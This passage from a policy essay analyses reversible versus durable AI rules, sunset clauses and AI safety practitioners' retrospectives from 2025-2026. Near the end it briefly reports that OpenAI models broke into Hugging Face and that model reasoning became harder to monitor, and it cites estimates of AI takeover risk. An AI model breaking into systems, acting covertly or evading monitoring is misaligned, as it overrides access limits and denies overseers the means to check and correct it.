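A permanent rule prevents an expected loss of 3 in each period (0.3 × 10) but costs 4, for a net loss of 1 per period and 2 in total. A reversible rule also loses 1 in the first period, but the government then keeps it only if AI is dangerous. The second period is therefore worth 0.3 × (10 − 4), or 1.8, which brings the total to +0.8. Being able to repeal the rule is worth the difference of 2.8, which equals the 0.7 chance of avoiding the cost of 4 in the second period.

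The government could also wait and adopt the rule in the second period if AI turns out to be dangerous. Waiting is worth +1.8, more than the reversible rule, because it avoids the loss in the first period. But this assumes that officials will learn whether AI is dangerous even without the rule. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, and calls it "independent learning". A duty to report on training runs might be the only way for officials to find out. In that case, a government that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. It would still expect the rule to lose 1 and would not adopt it. Waiting would be worth 0, so the reversible rule would be the best choice.

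Waiting also loses its advantage if the harm is permanent. If dangerous AI is left unregulated in the first period and causes a loss that continues through the second whatever the government does, a rule adopted in the second period would not prevent any of that loss.

| Choice | Knowledge arrives anyway | Only the rule produces knowledge | Knowledge arrives anyway, but early harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
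| Permanent rule | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Reversible rule | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wait, then decide | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |

Option value is not a general reason to delay regulation. Arrow and Fisher used it to argue for more caution about developing land, because people could not undo development. In AI, passing a law that is very hard to repeal and releasing a model that anyone can copy can both be irreversible, and a government has to judge which would be harder to live with if it proved a mistake.

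So far the example has assumed that the government acts correctly on what it learns. Let *q* be the chance that it repeals a rule that is needed. The reversible rule is then worth 0.8 − 1.8*q*, so it is worth having only if *q* is below about 0.44. The average executive order is much less likely than that to be repealed in the next presidential term, but this may not be true of an order that the parties disagree about. The government can also make the opposite mistake and keep a rule after learning that AI is harmless. If the chance of that is *k*, and the government never repeals a needed rule, the reversible rule is worth 0.8 − 2.8*k*, which falls to zero when *k* reaches about 0.29.

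These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the danger. If the rule prevented a loss of 100 in each period instead of 10, a permanent rule would be worth 52 and a reversible one 54.8 − 28.8*q*. A one-in-ten chance of mistaken repeal would then be enough to make the permanent rule slightly better. People therefore have good reason to want rules that are hard to repeal if they expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and rules that are easy to reverse if they expect moderate harms.

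In every version, the gain from reversal comes from acting on new knowledge. An election can change who governs without adding any evidence about whether AI is dangerous. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the government had learned little from the order's unfinished reporting duty, and the repeal ended a way of finding out whether the duty was needed. Trump's June 2026 order is closer to the kind of reversal the example supports, because it responded to evidence of what a new model could do.

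### Writing change into the law

One way legislators can plan for new evidence is to include a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, support sunset clauses for AI because the clauses make a rule's supporters show that it works. Utah included one in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires companies to disclose some uses of generative AI. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but that spring legislators narrowed the disclosure duty and extended the act to July 2027.

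A sunset clause can also limit a ban on regulation. The federal draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would end its bar on state laws about model development after three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety, praises the bill's federal safety rules but considers even this temporary bar too broad. It would stop states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029, when Bullock expects the risks to become harder to deny. For anyone who thinks the decisive period will end before the bar expires, a three-year bar is as bad as a permanent one.

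A review duty, such as California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53, requires someone to re-examine a rule regularly but leaves it in force in the meantime. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department has to consider, including whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both criteria favour a compute threshold over a secret capability benchmark like the one in Trump's 2026 order.

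SB 53 requires the department to review which companies the law should cover, but not whether the published frameworks and incident reports make anyone safer. That question already matters because, according to Bullock, xAI complies with a "barebones" framework that covers its safety practices only in general terms.

Some laws let an agency make the changes itself. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to adjust the compute threshold for the most capable general-purpose models, subject to objections from Parliament and the member governments. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general similar power over its definitions, but according to the California State Assembly, legislators replaced this with the yearly report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that any update now has to pass the Legislature. California therefore has a regular occasion to change its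 threshold but no faster way to do it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft combines both methods. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would require yearly recommendations on definitions from 2028 and let the Commerce Secretary write detailed rules.

Dickinson and Frazier also recommend "sunrise clauses", which delay a rule until the government is ready to enforce it. The European Commission made a similar proposal, since rejected, to tie the AI Act's high-risk duties to the arrival of technical standards. An open-ended condition gives companies that dislike a rule a reason to slow preparations for it.

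In experimental legislation, a government applies a rule, or an exemption from one, to a limited group for a limited time and studies the results. Utah's AI act set up a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test products under temporarily relaxed rules while officials consider what permanent rules to write. Such a trial suits products like mental-health chatbots, which many people use and whose problems show up within months. It would be a poor way to learn about a rare catastrophe, because a trial without an accident would provide very little evidence about the risk.

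### Whether expiry dates lead to real reviews

American states have used sunset laws since 1976, when Colorado passed the first. Baugus and Bose (2015) describe the usual arrangement, in which a law or board expires after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it, typically after a review by legislative staff or state auditors. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* describes a thorough version, in which staff publish a report on an agency, the public testifies, and the commission votes on whether to continue it. The Legislature must then generally pass a bill for the agency to survive.

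Reviews like this do close some agencies. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* reports that states terminated about 13 per cent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989. Most of the agencies terminated in Texas were minor, and many closed in the early years.

Florida's review of its trucking rules is a good example of one that worked. Before the rules were due to expire, a university study and a state audit examined them, and legislative committees gathered evidence from the industry and outside experts. Legislators then let the law lapse on 1 July 1980 and dealt with safety in two later bills, according to a document in the files of the Alaska Legislature. They had learned enough to tell which part of the old system still had a purpose.

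But thorough reviews are expensive, and many states gave up on them. The Center for Effective Government described a survey in which 32 of 45 states had at some point adopted a sunset process, and half of those had since dropped it. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the first reviews eliminated the least useful agencies, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to pass and the process became routine.

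The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* reports much larger benefits, citing a study of American states from 1963 to 2022 in which agency sunsets were associated with a rise of 27 to 60 per cent in economic output per person over time. An effect that large is hard to believe, because most of the agencies that closed were minor. A more plausible finding is that results depend on whether legislators are willing to let something expire and have the staff to review it properly.

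In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) examined temporary laws in Israel's parliament. Their share of all new laws rose from about 3 per cent in the first parliament to 15 per cent in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to a common belief that legislators always renew them. But Bar-Siman-Tov found little evidence that legislators use such laws to experiment and learn.

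Emergency powers have a worse record. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) cites case studies of counterterrorism laws that legislators often extended without further deliberation. It also reports three survey experiments in Israel that asked people whether to allow physical force in interrogations. People were more willing to approve the policy when it was offered as a temporary compromise, and more willing to extend it if it was already in force. An expiry date can therefore make a bad rule easier to pass while doing little to end it.

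Overall, the evidence suggests that a deadline forces legislators to make a decision but doesn't necessarily lead them to learn more first. A good review needs people who understand the subject, and they are scarce in AI. The European Union's unit for evaluating advanced models is small, so a serious review of the rules every two years would take some of its staff away from enforcing them.

### Investment and organised opposition

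Companies spend less on complying with a rule they expect to disappear. The reasoning is close to Arrow and Fisher's, which *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) links to the theory of business investment. A company that cannot recover its spending has a reason to wait until it knows more. Suppose a developer could build a testing laboratory for $10 million and save $3 million a year in fees to outside testers. The laboratory would pay for itself in a little over three years, so the developer would not build it for a rule likely to expire after two.

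If companies comply as cheaply as they can while they wait for a rule to expire, the rule will do less good than a lasting one would have, and reviewers may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. Short-lived rules also have less time to gain defenders through policy feedback. Companies have less reason to hold back when the spending has other uses. For example, a developer that improves its security to satisfy a law will still want protection from thieves after the law expires.

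An expiry date also makes a law easier to end, because opponents need only one veto player to block its renewal instead of having to persuade every veto player to repeal it. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The following June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a long renewal was still stalled. Part of the reason was political objection to the government's cybersecurity agency rather than to the law itself.

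AI safety rules would be especially exposed to this, because the companies they restrict can afford to lobby at every renewal and the people they protect mostly can't. The Wall Street Journal's *Recipe for a Regulatory Spring Cleaning* (2024) proposed ten-year expiry dates for federal regulations and counted it as an advantage that rules could end "without having to point fingers or face criticism". That makes useless rules easier to remove, but it also lets useful ones lapse without anyone having to explain why.

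### The claim that regulation only accumulates

People who work on AI safety often complain that AI rules are fragile, while critics of regulation complain that rules are too hard to remove. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, has argued for years that governments add rules and almost never remove them. *Addressing the Growing Problem of Regulatory Accumulation* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019) cites a survey which found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated and 17 per cent had been updated only once. Thierer proposes there that every technology rule expire within two years unless policymakers renew it. His earlier proposal, in *On Fast Firms, Slow Regulators, Antitrust & the Digital Economy* (Technology Liberation Front, 2012), set the limit at eighteen months.

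McKinley argues in *Sunrises without Sunsets* that the few people who benefit from a rule defend it, while everyone else is too busy to ask whether it still makes sense, an explanation close to policy feedback. Dickinson and Frazier add that one large state's mistake can spread. California's flammability standard for furniture became, in effect, a national one, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants whose health risks became clear only later.

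These arguments are partly right, and the referendum study of state policies supports them. But the 68 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a regulation that nobody has updated may still work well. The total number of rules can also grow while governments repeal many of them, if they add new ones faster.

AI rules have so far been different. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that several states, including Colorado, have already narrowed their first AI laws. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators never correct themselves, although Thierer's supporters could fairly reply that Colorado changed its law before companies had adapted to it, when a law is much easier to change.

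Temporary limits on regulation can also become permanent, since a limit, like a rule, creates beneficiaries who will defend it. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, asks Congress for a temporary ban on many new AI rules so that legislators can learn what is needed. One of Thierer's own precedents is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Congress wrote to last three years, kept renewing and made permanent in 2016. Another is a 2004 limit on safety rules for private human spaceflight, which Congress has extended several times and which now runs until 2028.

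The two complaints therefore apply in different circumstances. Rules tend to last when they have already taken effect, companies have paid to comply, a small group benefits and few other people are paying attention. They tend to be fragile when they are new, the parties disagree about them, one official can end them, or their costs fall on well-organised companies. Most AI rules from 2023 to 2026 are fragile, but the state laws on frontier developers could become durable as companies build their routines around them.

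Some parts of a law may also need to be easier to change than others. Dickinson and Frazier warn that compute thresholds written for a few extreme models will come to cover many ordinary ones, so a threshold should be easy to change. Incident reports give officials evidence they might not otherwise get, and in the worked example a rule that produces its own evidence is worth more than waiting. A legislature could let an agency adjust the threshold but require a full vote to end the reports, whereas California requires a full vote for both.

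## What people working on AI safety concluded from the reversals

Some people who work on AI safety saw the revocations and weakened pledges as a reason to move into technical research, while others saw them as a reason to campaign harder.

Practitioners know things that legal histories and experiments leave out, such as how officials react to a briefing or how much staff time a campaign takes. But they can't observe what would have happened without their own work, and many have a stake in the answer because they raise money for one kind of work or have built a career on it. People who gave up and left the field probably write fewer essays about it. Practitioners' judgements are therefore better evidence about obstacles and the effort required than about which approach would have worked.

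### Reactions in early 2025

Eight days after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, LintzA (2025) argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that many governance strategies, and probably some technical ones, were obsolete. The reasons included the new presidency, forecasts that very capable AI would arrive sooner, and the near catch-up of the Chinese company DeepSeek with American developers. LintzA advised people to give less weight to any plan that needed several years of work, to put more effort into public communication and contacts with the new administration, and to take jobs at leading developers, because outsiders might never see the most advanced models.

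This is a better argument for technical work than the argument from permanence. If governments won't act before very capable AI arrives, the developers' staff will largely determine how safe it is, and a technique only has to work for a few years. But the argument mainly supports technical work inside companies, and it depends on a political forecast. LintzA gave the Democrats a 20 per cent chance of winning the Senate in 2026, and they won it. One surprise doesn't make the forecast a bad one, but anyone who left policy work in 2025 because the political outlook seemed hopeless was relying on an outlook that could change within two years.

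The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had moved in the opposite direction, from technical research to public outreach. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites this shift. MIRI had come to believe that a catastrophe was very likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced systems. It explained this in its end-of-year update for 2024, so the revocation did not cause the shift. MIRI also thought little time was left, but it doubted that technical work could be finished soon enough.

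### Leicht's case for a new political strategy

In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht called the successes of 2023 "fleeting victories" and argued that the strategy behind them had stopped working. Safety advocates had often been the first experts to explain AI to a politician. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of them before founding the British institute and hosting the Bletchley summit. Politicians knew in 2023 that they didn't understand AI, but by 2025 they thought they did, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

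Leicht also thought that safety policy lacked every usual source of political support. Voters favoured regulation in polls but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans associated safety with the Democrats, who had not made it a priority. Safety rules also looked expensive, and quiet deals between the parties work best for cheap measures.

One reader compared people working on AI safety to the scientists who campaigned for a nuclear test ban in the 1950s. Those scientists relied on their expertise for influence, which left them vulnerable when equally qualified scientists told Congress that a ban was a bad idea. The comparison supports the diagnosis, but the Senate still approved a limited ban in 1963, so advocates can lose their status as neutral experts and still achieve some of their goals.

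Leicht warned against renaming safety "security" without changing the agenda, because officials would notice. The history of the American testing centre fits this warning, since its mandate changed along with its name. Leicht also warned against accepting "politically poisoned wins" such as state AI bills, because they would do little about the most advanced systems and would let opponents blame the safety movement for every unpopular clause.

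The second warning has held up less well, because SB 53 became a model for other states. But SB 53 demanded less of companies than SB 1047, which fits the point that less demanding measures pass more easily.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, treated the loss of interest as part of a cycle. Whittlestone recommended drafting rules that had no chance of being adopted at the time, so that they would be ready when interest returned. A startling new capability or a conspicuous failure might revive that interest within months. Meanwhile, advocates could support measures that also served other aims, such as helping governments monitor AI or prepare for a crisis.

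Interest did return in the spring of 2026, but Saif Khan complained that officials were unprepared. If he was right, few had followed this advice. In the model of value over time, drafting rules in advance raises the rate of reinstatement. Comparing only revocations would leave out this effect.

### Whether companies adopt safety techniques unprompted

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws. In 2025 he published a series of posts, partly to raise money for the center. *An Activist View of AI Governance* summarises the posts as arguing that the field had about three governance researchers for every advocate and needed about three advocates for every researcher.

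Green-Lowe thought that good technical ideas spread by themselves because developers want reliable systems and inventors want credit, but that policy ideas face organised opponents and compete for very little attention. He imagined a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. The aide would have one hour a year for each proposal, which interruptions might cut to 20 or 30 minutes. In his view, the effect of policy work is the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy, so excellent research achieves nothing if nobody promotes it.

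A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post, took the first half of this reasoning as an argument for technical work. The reader argued that safe AI sells better than unsafe AI, so companies would use a solution to alignment if it didn't reduce performance too much. The reader thought this approach more promising than trying to out-lobby an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe agreed that "industry will spontaneously adopt most of the good technical AI safety ideas" and explained that the series compared advocacy with policy research, not with technical research. The reader then accepted the case for advocacy.

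The two writers settled their disagreement with a claim that the record only partly supports. Companies adopted training from human feedback without being told to, but OpenAI held back a working text watermark until European law required one. Both writers had limited the claim to affordable techniques, which excludes many of the cases where advocating for a rule would matter most.

The reader also argued that people who are good at AI research are seldom good at political persuasion, so their time is harder to move between the two than money is. A donor could therefore reasonably shift funding towards advocacy while most researchers kept doing research.

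### Whether a one-party order invited its own repeal

In the same discussion, one participant argued that safety advocates had taken technocratic proposals to whoever was in power, and that Biden's adoption of them in Executive Order 14110 was enough to turn Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported. The order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. Further laws were needed, and acting without Congress made them harder to pass.

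The reply was that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, so an executive order would appeal to anyone who thought time was short. The executive order had also made safety testing more prominent, and a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them. Another participant thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, "but weakly", and pointed to their interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. In 2025, Green-Lowe found that Republican congressional staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the administration's position.

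Later events suggest that the opposition was real but weak. Trump's administration revoked the order but kept government testing and expanded it in 2026. It is less clear that bipartisan support would have saved the reporting duty. The two bills that the House Science Committee backed unanimously in 2026 do not restrict companies, and the bipartisan draft that would put duties on developers has not passed. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, so resistance to such duties is not entirely partisan.

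### "Have we already lost?"

The most detailed retrospective is the series *Have we already lost?*, written quickly in April 2026 by someone who had worked on the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, an early form of frontier safety framework. The first part, *Have we already lost?*, sets out the plan as the author understood it in 2024:

1. Buy time, mainly through companies' promises to pause if their models became dangerous.
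2. Build AI systems that could do useful research, and keep them under control with techniques that might be crude.
3. Use the systems' work to find technical and political solutions for more powerful AI.

The techniques in the second step only had to work on systems that could double or triple researchers' productivity. The techniques hardly needed to last, but they depended on the pledges for time, so someone following this plan could not have treated losing the pledges as good news for technical work. One reader objected that this was the plan of a group around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not of the whole field.

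The second part, *Have we already lost?*, concludes that pledges by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model, xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026, and even Anthropic had loosened the policy that others imitated. AI had also progressed fast enough that it might do nearly all coding by 2028, which left less time for any plan.

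The technical disappointments include attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, a programme to make models reveal what they know, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, and AI scientists that would have no goals of their own. These efforts aimed to solve large parts of the problem rigorously, and if they had succeeded, they would have been the technical work most likely to last. Their slow progress therefore weakens the argument from permanence more than the failure of a few quick fixes would. These admissions carry more weight than the same criticism from a rival because they come from someone who helped develop the pledges and supported the wider plan.

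The author also estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Readers disputed the estimate, and one thought a related claim about independence from the company was false for governance but plausible for technical work. If the estimate is right, much technical safety research depends on one company's priorities.

The third part, *Have we already lost?*, still answers its title question with no. Its reasons for hope include public distrust of AI and the survival of most government institutes and company safety teams, many of which had grown. Improvised alignment methods had also worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, their written reasoning was still fairly honest, and none had deliberately sabotaged a developer's work.

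A reader replied that this was only what some pessimists had predicted for models at that stage. The evidence has since become less reassuring, because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and written reasoning has become harder to monitor. The hope about institutions has held up better, though the institutions now have narrower mandates and less secure access to models.

### Whether alignment research made things worse

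In 2026 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *What just happened?*, the second of his retrospective posts, that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable, and that their work helped the three leading companies advance "under the banner of safety". If he is right, the permanence of technical work is partly a drawback, because nobody can withdraw a published method that speeds up the development of dangerous systems, whereas a government can repeal a bad rule.

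Readers of the first post, *What just happened?*, asked what would have happened otherwise. Capabilities may be easier to advance than alignment, in which case no available strategy would have produced a much better balance. Some readers also thought the world was better off with Anthropic than with a less cautious company in its place.

Ngo places more hope in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. But one early contributor to the field saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are building. Its theorems will stay true, but they may not apply to those systems.

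An August 2026 essay on LessWrong discussed a related charge, that people in alignment had acted badly because they underestimated their own power. Its author thought the best missed opportunity was a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to stop together when a model passed an agreed threshold on an independently run test. Instead, each company wrote its own conditions. But Meta in 2024 and xAI in 2025 came close enough to the leaders that a pact among the three would not have been enough.

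One author concluded that preventing a catastrophe would take far more political power than the AI safety community had. One piece of evidence was a planned protest march in Washington, which needed 100,000 pledges and had 1,105 on 19 June and 1,221 on 11 August. At that rate, it would take more than a century to reach its target.

### A survey and some changes of mind

In February 2026 the organisers of a private meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Respondents could choose up to three areas, from a list of 14, that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States came top. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent.

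A year after the revocation, this group did not think the next dollar should go to technical work. But the survey had no question about reversibility, and respondents may have thought technical research already had enough money. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and complained that the organisers had recommended influential memos to them. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

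Some researchers had changed their minds for reasons unrelated to policy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because current methods seemed likely to be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. If they are right, further technical work is worth less because earlier work succeeded. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also takes a more hopeful view than its author once did, but estimates that alignment work is only 10 to 20 per cent complete and not on course to finish in time.

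Some people still doubted that politics was going well after federal testing returned in June 2026. That summer the head of a French think tank, who disclosed an interest as an advocate, argued in an essay that political will was a greater constraint than research. Officials had asked whether Mythos was "just hype", and those who took it seriously seldom looked beyond cyberattacks. The essay proposed having at least one advocate for every governance researcher.

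The essay relied partly on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent with roughly the present effort and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt responded that the reduction now looked significantly smaller, and the essay raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. By the revised figures, an agreement would still remove more than half the risk. But these figures assume that governments reach the agreement, so they don't measure how much an extra advocate would achieve.
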